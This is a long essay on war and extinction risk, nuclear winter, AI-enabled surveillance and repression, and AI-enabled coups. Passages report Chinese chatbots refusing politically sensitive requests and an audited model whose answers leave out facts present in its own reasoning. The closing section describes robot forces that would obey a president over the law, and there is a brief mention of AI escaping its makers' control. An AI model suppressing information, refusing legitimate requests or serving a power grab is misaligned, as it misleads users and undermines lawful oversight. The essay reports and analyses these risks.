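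A more basic limit is that the statistics count battle deaths, while most victims of a nuclear war would be civilians at home. Only one war in the data involved nuclear weapons, with two bombs dropped at its end. No war has involved an engineered pandemic or a hundred thousand autonomous drones. So the record gives good reason to take a very large war this century seriously, but to judge whether a war could kill everyone, we have to look at how the weapons would do it.

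### Could a war kill everyone?

Nuclear explosions could not directly change civilisation's course for good. The world has about 12,000 warheads, and commanders would aim them at missile bases, ports and cities, mostly in the northern hemisphere. Someone on a farm in New Zealand would be in danger mainly from the war's effects on climate and trade.

An engineered disease is more worrying, because it could reach places that no commander chose to attack. The Soviet Union produced smallpox as a weapon even though its own people could have caught it. But a disease that kills quickly may stop spreading, and one that spreads for months before killing would still have to reach island villages, submarine crews and remote research stations to kill everyone. Autonomous weapons would have to find those people too, and somebody would have to keep building and fuelling the weapons as the economy that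 supplied them disappeared.

Even if humanity went extinct, another civilisation might eventually replace it. MacAskill, in his essay for Forethought, thinks it more likely than not that another intelligent species would evolve on Earth and build a civilisation, provided most other mammals survived. If that didn't happen, he gives about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Together, these estimates imply at most about a 25 per cent chance that this part of the universe would stay empty. They are guesses about events hundreds of millions of years away. If they are roughly right, much of the long-run loss from extinction depends on whether humanity's successors would do worse than humanity, which is even harder to know.

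### Nuclear winter

Famine caused by a nuclear war could kill far more people than the explosions and fires. Explosions over cities start fires, which can merge into a firestorm whose rising heat carries soot upwards. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, has almost no rain, so soot that reaches it can stay there for years. The soot absorbs sunlight, the ground below cools, and harvests fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

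In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine could kill more than two billion people after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. The US-Russia scenario involved 4,400 weapons and put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The study assumed that countries would stop trading food, which seems plausible, though governments might ration food better than the model allowed.

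The most thorough recent review is *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested from the National Academies, the country's scientific academies. It uses smaller wars as its baselines. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, and the National Academies committee thinks a country is more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. The committee did no new modelling and left out radioactive fallout, so it offers no death toll of its own. The review describes a chain of effects from explosions to fires, soot, weather, crops and society, with uncertainty growing at every step. It identifies the fires, and the effects on ecosystems and people, as especially uncertain.

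Scientists disagree most about how much soot would rise high enough to cool the climate. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated a war with 100 weapons and concluded that serious global cooling was highly unlikely. Critics answered that Reisner had modelled a suburb of Atlanta, which has much less to burn than a crowded South Asian city. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have doubted it. He thinks the laboratories' interest in nuclear spending has shaped their judgement. But many of the university scientists hope their findings will discourage a first strike.

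These motives are a reason to read both sides carefully, but knowing them doesn't show how high the soot would rise. Better data on what modern cities contain and how they burn would help much more. A UN scientific panel will report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. A famine that kills billions is a serious possibility after a large nuclear war, but nobody can yet put a reliable probability on it.

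### Would the survivors rebuild?

If nine people in ten died, which is worse than Xia's estimate for the largest war, about 800 million would remain, roughly the world's population in 1750, shortly before the Industrial Revolution. In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez examined whether such losses could lead to extinction within a few decades. She thought extinction very unlikely if 90 per cent of people died, even with ruined infrastructure and a colder climate. She was less sure about a disaster that left only one person in ten thousand alive, about 800,000 people, but still thought humanity would probably survive.

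Part of the reason is that food stocks that could feed eight billion people for four months could feed 800 million for more than three years. In a famine they wouldn't last that long, because people who eventually starved would eat much of the food first, and survivors might not be able to reach the rest. But people would be spread across many climates, and some regions, such as Australia and New Zealand, could probably still grow food.

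People could survive a collapse without rebuilding civilisation, however. Grey and Segerie cite Rodriguez for doubting that a collapse would be permanent, but Rodriguez wrote mainly about whether people would die out soon afterwards. Haydn Belfield's *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023) considers whether civilisation would recover. One reason to expect recovery is that people invented farming independently in several parts of the world. Survivors would also start with domesticated crops, libraries and millions of tonnes of refined metal in the ruins. They would know that electricity and vaccines were possible, which people in 1750 did not.

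The best-known reason to doubt that survivors could rebuild industry is that much of the easiest coal and oil is gone. Britain industrialised by burning coal that miners could dig out with simple tools. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues for leaving accessible coal in the ground, partly in case survivors need it. They could use charcoal and water power instead, but industry might then take many centuries to return. Even a thousand-year delay would be short compared with a million-year future, provided that nothing else went wrong in the meantime.

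So a collapse without recovery seems improbable, even after a war worse than most nuclear planners expect. But a rebuilt civilisation could be very different from ours. It might never reinvent democracy, or it might be gentler and more wary of war. The change would be permanent, but hardly anyone could predict its direction.

### Control of the world by one victor

A victor could change the long-run future without destroying much if its lead were large enough for complete world domination. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. In military terms, it requires the ability to disarm every rival. The nearest thing to a test is the period when only the United States had atomic bombs, from its first explosion in July 1945 to the Soviet Union's in August 1949.

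The American nuclear lead was smaller than it sounds. The United States had nine atomic bombs in the middle of 1946 and 13 a year later, and only a few dozen aircraft that could drop them. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. They concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Red Army from advancing into western Europe. The monopoly also did not deter Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

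The lead was also shorter than American officials expected. In 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Soviet scientists had help from spies, most importantly the physicist Klaus Fuchs, and their first bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. American leaders never seriously tried to use those four years to conquer the Soviet Union. They even proposed putting atomic energy under international control, on terms that Moscow rejected.

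This history shows that a monopoly on one terrible weapon may not be enough to rule the world. A lead in AI could be different because AI might speed up research on all weapons and defences at once. MacAskill expects that once AI does most research, progress could accelerate so much that even a small lead would become decisive. If two countries' research capacity doubles every year, a six-month lead gives one country about 1.4 times the capacity of the other. If AI shortens the doubling time to one month, the same lead gives it 64 times the capacity.

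But weapons must be built as well as designed. If a new missile defence would normally need ten years of research and three years of construction, making the research ten times faster cuts the total from 13 years to four, only about a threefold speed-up. A rival can use the three years of construction to copy the design or build something that defeats it. Robots that ran factories might shorten construction a lot, and a cyber attack needs no factory. A leader might therefore try to disable its rivals' command networks first, though it could not fully rehearse the attack without revealing it.

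Theft could end an AI lead more quickly than it ended the atomic monopoly. The Soviet Union had the plans for a bomb in 1945 but still had to find uranium and build a reactor. A spy who copied an AI model would have a working system and would mainly need enough advanced chips to run it. A leader that kept both its models and the chip supply secure would be in a much stronger position than the United States was in the 1940s.

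Nuclear retaliation is a larger obstacle. In 1946 no rival could hit back with nuclear weapons, but a nuclear-armed state that tried to rule the world today would face eight others. It would have to disarm all of them except its allies, and missile submarines would make the strongest very hard to disarm. The attacker would also need great confidence in weapons it had never used in war.

A decisive strategic advantage looks out of reach with anything like today's military AI. MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all others. His scenario is harder to dismiss, because no country has ever been far ahead in the research that produces all weapons, and the years after 1945 are a poor guide to what such a country could do. It could control the world only if its lead lasted longer than it took to build the weapons and its government was willing to use them. For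 the change to count as permanent, the victor would also have to stop everyone else from rearming, perhaps for centuries.

### Emergency powers

War can damage institutions even in a country that wins. In August 1939 the British Parliament gave ministers power to make almost any regulation they thought necessary for defence. Under one of these, Regulation 18B, the home secretary detained more than 1,800 people without trial. The government also postponed elections for the whole war in Europe. It abolished Regulation 18B when Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in July voters removed Winston Churchill at the height of his fame. But the British had to carry identity cards until 1952.

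Egypt's government declared a state of emergency during its war with Israel in June 1967. It allowed the police to hold people without charge and special courts to try civilians. The government lifted it in 1980, a year after making peace, but restored it in 1981 when Islamist soldiers assassinated President Anwar Sadat. His successor, Hosni Mubarak, renewed it until an uprising removed him in 2011. It expired in 2012, but a later president declared a new one in 2017, which lasted until 2021.

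The two cases differ mainly in who could end the powers. British ministers had to ask Parliament to renew the law every year, and they faced an election. Voters couldn't remove Egypt's rulers, who found that powers granted for a foreign war were useful against opponents at home. A government that installed AI surveillance during a war might find it just as useful afterwards.

Even Egypt's emergency lasted decades, though, rather than thousands of years. Cooperation between states can also improve after a war. The Second World War was followed by the United Nations and by a union of European countries that had fought each other for centuries. The Mershon Center reports Braumoeller's view that such international orders help keep the peace among their members, at least for a while, but make war with rival orders more likely.

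### War as a risk factor

Extinction or lasting world domination would change the long-run future directly, and domination seems more plausible if AI comes to do most weapons research. A collapse would change it only if recovery failed or took a permanently different path. War is also a risk factor because it can damage institutions and cooperation, but something else would still have to go wrong, such as an engineered pandemic that hostile governments failed to contain or a rushed AI project that escaped its makers' control.

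The indirect danger could still be larger than the direct one. If the existential risk from all other causes is 0.1 per cent a year, and distrust after a great war doubles it for 50 years, the total risk over that period rises from about 4.9 to 9.5 per cent. That increase of 4.6 percentage points is more than the war would add directly if it had a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction. Nobody has measured how much a great war would raise these other risks, and it could lower them if it frightened governments into cooperating, as the last one partly did.

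## How do governments use AI to control people, and how well does it work?

A regime could also damage the long-run future without fighting anyone, if AI helped it stop opponents at home before they became dangerous. Dictators had secret police long before computers, so AI's importance depends on how much it adds to what they could already do. Repression used to take a lot of people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and perhaps 180,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million, or roughly one employee or informer for every 60 people. To watch its population as closely by the same methods, China would need about 23 million staff and informers.

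### The work of repression

Suppose a woman in Leipzig in the 1980s hosts meetings of a banned environmental group. The Stasi would first have to collect information about her. Its staff opened about 90,000 letters a day, and informers reported what their friends and colleagues said. A modern state gets much of this information automatically, because phones, payment systems and street cameras record what people do.

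The Stasi then had to link the information to a person. An officer with a photograph of a stranger entering the woman's flat might have had to show it to one informer after another until somebody recognized the face. Facial-recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers and, within seconds, finds the closest match among millions of identity photographs. A database can also combine records of the stranger's journeys, purchases and phone contacts in a single file.

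A government that monitors people has to decide which of them are dangerous. In the Stasi, a case officer read the reports and used his judgement. Software can flag everyone who meets a rule, such as phoning three known activists in a month, or it can learn from past cases which patterns tend to come before a protest.

Governments still mostly need people to intervene, such as police to make arrests, but there are exceptions. In June 2022, customers of several Chinese banks planned to gather in Zhengzhou to demand their frozen savings. Officials turned the Covid health codes on 1,317 people's phones red, which barred them from trains and public buildings although they were not ill. This caused a national scandal, and the authorities punished five officials.

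Finally, a regime can shape what people read and say, so that fewer of them think of organising. East Germany controlled its newspapers but couldn't stop most of its citizens from watching West German television. Software can now delete a post moments after it appears, and a chatbot can refuse to discuss a subject.

AI saves the most labour in recognising people and sorting records. It saves much less once police have to knock on doors.

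### Xinjiang

The best-documented attempt to combine all this is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which police use in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most Uyghurs live. According to Sania and colleagues, its inputs include medical, biometric, electricity, location and phone data, and records of second-hand cars. Officials can also enter whether someone has donated to a mosque. Some of the cameras that feed the platform run software meant to pick out Uyghur faces.

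In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the app that police used with the platform and found that it prompted officers to investigate people who used too much electricity, avoided their neighbours or often left home by the back door. According to a leaked official bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps that the government calls training centres and put another 706 in criminal detention.

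Despite the advanced cameras, the decisions about whom to detain apparently came from simple rules rather than machine learning, according to Sania and colleagues. Nobody has shown that these rules predict violence, but a government willing to detain thousands of harmless people doesn't need accurate predictions. Arbitrary rules may even help it control people, because those who can't tell what will get them into trouble avoid anything that might.

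Xinjiang's government also hired many people. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted advertisements for more than 90,000 security jobs in about a year from August 2016, and the region's security spending nearly doubled in 2017. Officials stayed in Uyghur homes to observe the families. The software made a huge police force more effective rather than replacing it. The state has also merged digital technology with grassroots organisations elsewhere in China, as Deng, Demes and Chen describe in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*.

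### Moscow and Tehran

Moscow's Sfera system recognises faces in the metro. The city introduced it as a modern way for passengers to pay, according to Sania and colleagues, but it also draws on passport and other government databases. By 2022 police had used it to identify and detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Many past protesters also said that police arrested them before big public holidays, when no protest had begun. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts the police and intelligence services from its limits.

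Even a small protest can draw police attention. In Russia in August 2019, Nikolai Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of him online and arrested him in the metro a week later, and a court fined him. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights concluded that police had probably used facial recognition to find him, and that Russia had violated his rights.

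Iran has used cameras and phones to enforce its law that women must cover their hair. Police said that between April and June 2023 they sent nearly a million text messages warning the owners of cars in which they had seen unveiled women. They confiscated about 2,000 cars. An app called Nazer lets approved members of the public report a car's number plate, and the owner then gets a warning. United Nations investigators reported in 2025 that the government had also used drones to look for unveiled women and installed facial recognition at the gate of a Tehran university.

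The campaign frightened many women, and some lost their cars, but it did not restore obedience. By 2025 many women in Tehran went out bareheaded, and the government had held back a harsher law for fear of unrest. The difference from Moscow is probably partly due to the number of people involved. Facial recognition takes away the safety of being anonymous in a crowd, and police can visit every person in a protest of a few hundred. But the state may be unable to punish millions of women who break a rule together, even if it knows who they are.

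### Surveillance in democracies

Democracies buy similar tools. The American company Flock Safety sells number-plate cameras to police, businesses and residents' associations in more than 6,000 cities, and officers in one town can often search the cameras of another. They are supposed to record a reason for each search, but many enter reasons too vague to audit. Sania and colleagues also describe informal sharing that lets federal agencies get round state laws on the data. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a Texas officer searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion.

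Thirteen British police forces scan faces in the street from vans and compare them with a watch list. No specific law governs this. University of Essex researchers who observed trials in London reported in 2019 that they could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. The technology has improved a lot since then. By its own count, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and had ten false alerts.

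In the United States, immigration agencies have combined these tools fastest. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed in April 2025 to pay Palantir about $30 million for software that helps it choose whom to deport and follow each case. Its agents can also use a phone app to photograph a stranger and search government databases for the face. Congressman Bennie Thompson said that ICE officials had told Congress an agent could trust a match over a birth certificate. If so, a false match could lead agents to detain an American citizen.

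In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department planned to use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas, and to cancel the visas of those it found. This comes closer to political repression than deporting people who have no right to stay, which every democracy does and which is not in itself repressive. Students who fear such a search may well avoid saying anything about Gaza.

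Sania and colleagues compared Flock, the British vans, Sfera and the IJOP with Israel's Lavender targeting system and a Dutch system called SlimmeCheck. They found features that make abuse easier, such as merged databases and weak oversight, in both democracies and autocracies. Central control of the IJOP can make abuse hard to stop because nobody in Xinjiang is in a position to object. The scattered ownership of Flock's cameras in the United States can have the same effect because nobody is clearly responsible.

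SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam built to detect welfare fraud, suggests that one difference is whether anyone can stop a harmful system. Tests before its full launch showed that it was more likely to wrongly flag people with foreign nationalities, and officials dropped it after audits found that it did worse than the existing method. It is the only one of the six systems that a government is confirmed to have abandoned, and outsiders evaluated only it and the British vans. But six cases cannot establish a pattern, especially since the researchers picked systems with plenty of public information in English. They also looked for features that enable abuse and left those that restrain it to later work, so their finding is compatible with a large difference in how often abuse happens and whether anyone can end it.

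### Does surveillance prevent protest?

The effect of surveillance is hard to measure because police buy it where they expect trouble. A city with many cameras and many protests might have had even more protests without the cameras. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem in measuring the effect of facial recognition in China.

One study matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of world news, with almost three million government purchasing records. The data covered China's prefectures, which are larger than counties and smaller than provinces. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the figures typically vary, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter, and they also bought more cameras.

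To test whether the purchases reduced unrest, the economists used the weather, which police can't control. When people are already protesting elsewhere in China, thunder or rain in a prefecture can affect whether its residents join in. In prefectures whose police had one standard deviation more AI, weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect, bringing, for example, three extra incidents instead of four. Where police had also bought more cameras to go with the AI, the weather's effect fell by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference.

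AI that hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies bought had no such effect, which counts against the explanation that well-run cities both buy AI and have contented residents. The result still has weaknesses. The purchases, unlike the weather, were not random. The estimate of one quarter was statistically significant by the usual test in only two of four versions. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the database doesn't record how many people took part.

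Police departments in ordinary Chinese cities also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is direct evidence that software can replace some of the kind of staff the Stasi needed, at least where police do not attempt anything on the scale of Xinjiang.

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) predicted that surveillance would lead dictators to arrest more people and spend less on the public. Dictators usually don't know who their committed opponents are, because people hide their views. They can respond by spending money on everyone, so that moderate critics don't protest and the committed opponents have nobody to lead. If surveillance identifies those opponents, jailing a hundred of them may cost less than improving welfare for half a million people.

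Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police network that reached different parts of China at different times. Its first phase linked population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. He compared changes in security spending in counties that had the system by 2005 with those in counties that got it later. The system raised security spending by about 4 to 12 per cent, depending on the estimation method.

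The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts between 2008 and 2012. Using a list of 4,531 political detentions, Xu found about 0.1 more political prisoners a year in each pilot county, against an average of 0.13, so the number almost doubled. Welfare spending also grew more slowly in counties with the first-phase system, and pilot counties ended up with about 2 per cent fewer hospital beds than he would otherwise have expected. The slowdown in public spending was larger than the rise in security spending, so higher police budgets alone do not explain it.

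Human rights groups compiled much of the list of prisoners and must have missed cases, though that matters less when comparing changes over time. A bigger limitation is that most of this technology was not AI, and police added facial recognition only later. The study shows how better information affects repression. AI provides more such information, but the size of its effect could be quite different.

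The effect may also wear off. By 2017 the pilot counties had no more political prisoners than the others. Xu suggests that police had already arrested most dissidents or that those still free had learned to hide, but he cannot tell which from his data. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring makes people in China follow everyday rules more carefully, but that they get used to being monitored and reassess the risk of disobeying.

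### Selling surveillance abroad

Repression at home can help companies sell the same tools abroad. Beraja and colleagues found that a Chinese company that won its first police contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, many of them for ordinary businesses. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same economists counted 201 facial recognition export deals from China and 128 from the United States. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China in years when they had unrest at home, but the economists found no such pattern in purchases from the United States. Schneier's *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (2025) quotes a description of China as the largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology.

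A government's purchase of surveillance cameras is weak evidence that it uses them to repress people effectively. Some buyers do use them against opponents. In 2020 Ugandan police said that Huawei cameras had helped them trace suspects after protests over the arrest of the opposition candidate Bobi Wine. But to use the cameras well, a government also needs a reliable database of its citizens' faces, steady electricity and trained staff. The studies of China describe a state that has all of these, and a poorer country may get much less from the same cameras.

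### Language models as censors

Language models can often recognise irony and allusion that a banned-word filter misses. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for training a model to flag sensitive posts. One example used the old saying "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", a possible hint about a leader losing power. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian think tank ASPI, describes how the Chinese Communist Party uses such models to automate censorship, widen surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads.

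Chatbots can also distort what people learn. When ASPI's researchers showed an Alibaba model a photograph of a protest against abuses in Xinjiang, it described people "holding signs with incorrect statements", according to Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026). *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, found that the model rarely refused outright. More often, its visible reasoning contained facts about government or protest that its final answer left out, so a user who reads only the answer may not notice the omission.

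In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI models the same political requests, changing only whether they were set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese models refused much more often when the setting was China. Their refusals depended more on whether a request would help people act together than on whether it criticised the government, and they were reluctant to help organise even peaceful rallies in the government's favour. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) found a similar pattern among China's human censors, who often left harsh criticism online but removed posts that might bring crowds together.

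The models copied this policy imperfectly. They also refused some requests that merely criticised the government, and the strictest models were not the hardest to trick. The experiment doesn't prove that Chinese regulation caused the refusals, since the models also differ in their training data and design. But the pattern appeared in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so a student in Nairobi who uses one may face some of Beijing's limits even if no Chinese official tried to reach her.

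None of these studies measures whether a chatbot's refusal makes anyone less likely to protest. People can still ask a friend or use a foreign model through a VPN. But even a small inconvenience puts many people off, and most users don't particularly want to get around censorship.

### What frightened people tell a ruler

In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI may also make dictators worse informed. Frightened people don't say what they think, so a surveillance system trained on their words gives officials a false picture. When officials act on it, their policies make people angrier or more afraid, and the next batch of data is even less accurate.

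Suppose, for example, that 20 per cent of the population opposes the government and half of these opponents say so online. Police software can identify 10 per cent of the population as critics, and about 11 per cent of everyone else is secretly opposed. After a wave of arrests, nobody has changed their mind, but only one opponent in 20 still dares to speak. The police can now identify just 1 per cent of the population as critics, so opposition appears to have fallen tenfold, while hidden opponents make up about 19 per cent of everyone else.

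Eddie Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* offers some evidence for the effect. Yang trained AI on Chinese censorship data and found that it was less accurate at spotting forbidden material when there had been more censorship and repression beforehand. Accuracy fell most during crises, when people suddenly said what they really thought. More data of the same kind did not fix this, but data from freer societies helped.

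This argument applies most strongly to systems that read opinions, and much less to records of where people go, whom they phone and what they buy, which are harder to fake every day for years. The Moscow police did not need to know what Glukhin privately believed. Xu adds that a government can reduce the problem by keeping its surveillance and most of its arrests quiet, since people who don't know they are being watched have less reason to pretend. So the evidence suggests that AI is better at helping a ruler find known opponents than at helping him measure his popularity.

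Predicting who will become an opponent is harder still. Suppose a city of ten million contains 1,000 people who would organise a protest. Software that detects 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 900 organisers and about 100,000 other people. That list would be nearly useless to a cautious government, though a ruthless one might detain everyone on it. It would then need somewhere to hold them, and the detentions would give their families a new reason to hate it.

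A ruler might hope for honest advice from more capable AI, since it has no family to protect, but it could also tell him or his subjects things he doesn't want to hear. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent removed a chatbot called BabyQ after it answered "no" when someone asked whether it loved the Communist Party. Training can suppress such answers, but a model that avoids criticizing the government can't alert the ruler to corrupt officials and failing policies. Liu and colleagues point out that autocrats often tolerate some criticism because it reveals these problems.

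In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that authoritarian states are as likely as democracies to lose control of autonomous AI. His case rests on legal theory, not on evidence of a regime losing control. Today's surveillance systems mostly match faces and search records, and don't generate opinions. His argument would matter more for a regime that relied on AI to govern.

### Fewer protests and longer rule

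The studies of Chinese counties and prefectures could not show that AI helps a regime survive, because the Communist Party ruled all of these places throughout the periods studied. Beraja and colleagues say they don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

In *The Digital Dictators* (2020), Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright compared 91 dictatorships between 2000 and 2017, of which 37 collapsed. Those that survived had used more digital repression on average than the others. But digital repression includes blocking websites and shutting down the internet as well as surveillance, and little of it involved AI. Rich and well-organised regimes can also afford better technology, and would probably have lasted longer than the others even without it.

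Protest is only one of the ways dictatorships end. The political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by irregular means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed about two-thirds of them and popular uprisings about a tenth. A regime with a 4 per cent chance of falling each year would have an expected life of 25 years. If protest accounted for a fifth of that risk, which is a generous assumption, and AI cut the risk from protest by a quarter, the total risk would drop to 3.8 per cent and the regime's expected life would rise to about 26 years. The gain would be larger if the same systems also caught disloyal officers. Xu thinks surveillance may also reduce the danger of a military takeover, because a ruler who stops protests early relies less on soldiers.

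East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, knew a great deal about the opposition in 1989, but the government still fell. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. Thousands of armed police and soldiers were waiting, but local leaders had no clear order from Berlin and let the march go ahead. Facial recognition could have identified the marchers by the next morning, but it would not have made the police and soldiers willing to shoot them.

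## Could a small group use AI to seize a state?

Dictators and elected leaders both need soldiers to guard them, officials to collect taxes and workers to run power stations. Any of these people can refuse to help. An AI-enabled coup would use machines to do the work of those who refuse.

### Two refusals

The day before the Leipzig march, the East German leader Erich Honecker ordered regional party secretaries to prevent any further "riots". The authorities assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers and part-time militiamen from local workplaces, and planned to split up any march and arrest its leaders. According to Hertle's *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen*, five militia companies turned up at only 40 to 58 per cent of full strength. Half the militiamen had stayed at home or changed sides.

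Hertle thinks the commanders then lost the will to act because the number of marchers was unexpectedly large. He writes that the police chief got the interior minister's approval at 6.35 p.m. to hold his forces back. *October 9, 1989*, a page by the Museum in der Runden Ecke in the Stasi's old Leipzig headquarters, instead credits the acting head of the local party, who withdrew the order himself because he could not reach Honecker by telephone. In both versions the commanders gave up without finding out whether the men who had come would attack the crowd.

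In August 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials tried to take power in Moscow while holding President Mikhail Gorbachev prisoner. Their opponents gathered at the Russian parliament around Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. *Yeltsin Says Yes to 20 Men*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports his account of what happened next. Superiors ordered about 20 commanders of Alpha, the KGB's elite anti-terrorist group, to storm the building, and threatened them with court martial and execution. One by one, the commanders refused. Their superiors postponed the attack four times, from 6 p.m. to 3 a.m., and the coup collapsed soon after dawn.

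Yeltsin had an obvious interest in praising men who had taken his side. But *The August Coup*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, also says that soldiers and elite KGB units refused to fire on demonstrators or disperse them. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) gives a slightly different account, in which the plotters cancelled the attack because they were almost certain their troops would disobey. Either way, the plotters had far more force than the people in the parliament but could not use it.

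### How likely is everyone to obey?

Suppose a plot needs ten army units, and each obeys with probability 0.8, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten obey is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

So the plot fails about nine times in ten, even though each unit is likely to go along with it. If someone instead controls ten automated units through a single system that works 95 per cent of the time, all ten move 95 per cent of the time.

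This calculation makes human soldiers look like a stronger check than they are. A plot may not need every unit, and if six out of ten are enough, the chance of success rises from 11 to 97 per cent. Officers also don't make up their minds independently. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, interviewed officers who had lived through coups in Ghana. Most told him that they had backed the side they expected to win, and that their political beliefs had little to do with the choice.

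Singh calls a coup a coordination game, meaning that each officer's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. In a 2022 Democracy Paradox podcast interview, *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion*, he adds that officers dread starting a civil war, and that some join the side that seems to be winning even though they would rather see it lose. Plotters therefore try to seize the broadcasting stations early. The Kellogg Institute quotes Singh as saying that they should announce they have already won rather than ask for support.

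If all ten commanders hear the same broadcast and draw the same conclusion, there might be an 80 per cent chance that they all obey and a 20 per cent chance that they all refuse. On average, eight units still obey. But compared with commanders deciding independently, the chance that all ten obey rises from 11 per cent to 80, and the chance that at least six obey falls from 97 per cent to 80. Human refusal is then more like one collective decision than ten separate ones, and plotters can influence it.

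Automated units could help with this too. Imagine that the most willing of ten commanders will join a coup once he sees two units moving, the next once he sees three, and so on up to eleven. Left to themselves, none of them moves. If a plotter sends out two automated units, the first commander joins, which is enough to persuade the second, and soon all ten have joined. So a plotter might need only enough machines to make everyone else believe he will win, rather than an automated army. A president could also use a few reliable machines to show that the government was still fighting.

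About half of all coup attempts during the Cold War succeeded, according to Singh. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) offers an explanation using a mathematical model in which plotters act as soon as their chances justify the risk of execution. The success rate therefore reflects how much risk plotters will accept, not how strong the government is. If the model is right, AI that made coups easier might lead to more attempts without making each one more likely to succeed. In the model, having more people does not in itself strengthen a plot, but weapons, command and closeness to power do. A few people in control of armed machines could have all three.

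Critics think Singh underestimates the importance of loyalty. Orbach points out that seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In July 1944, German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler assured their colleagues that the whole army had joined them, but the plot collapsed once it became clear that Hitler had survived the bomb. Both sides assumed that ordinary soldiers would not turn against him while he was alive. In Turkey in 2016, rebels took over a major television station, as Singh would have advised, but President Erdoğan spoke to the nation through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds an attempt in Ghana in 1967, when plotters controlled the messages but loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them.

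These cases don't refute Singh, because loyalty affects what officers expect their colleagues to do. An American colonel who heard a general declare himself president would expect nearly everyone else to stay loyal to the constitution, and so would probably stay loyal too. That may be one reason established democracies hardly ever have successful coups. Singh says that nobody knows the reason for certain, and that effective institutions may also catch plots early.

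AI could weaken either protection. Machines that obeyed the general would carry out unconstitutional orders unless someone had trained them to follow the constitution. A plot that needed fewer people would also be easier to hide. If each member has a 5 per cent chance of giving it away, a plot of 50 people has about an 8 per cent chance of staying secret, compared with about 86 per cent for a plot of three.

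### Three ways to gain obedient machines

The fullest account of how this might happen is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber attack. They also assume robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. They said this was far beyond the AI of the time, but thought it plausible within five or ten years. They estimate that if each AI system needed no more computing power than a human brain, companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030.

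The first danger is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. Suppose a country fears war and hurriedly buys robot soldiers. The president, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey him. Engineers train them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody decides which takes priority. If he later orders them to surround parliament and says the order is legal, they may obey.

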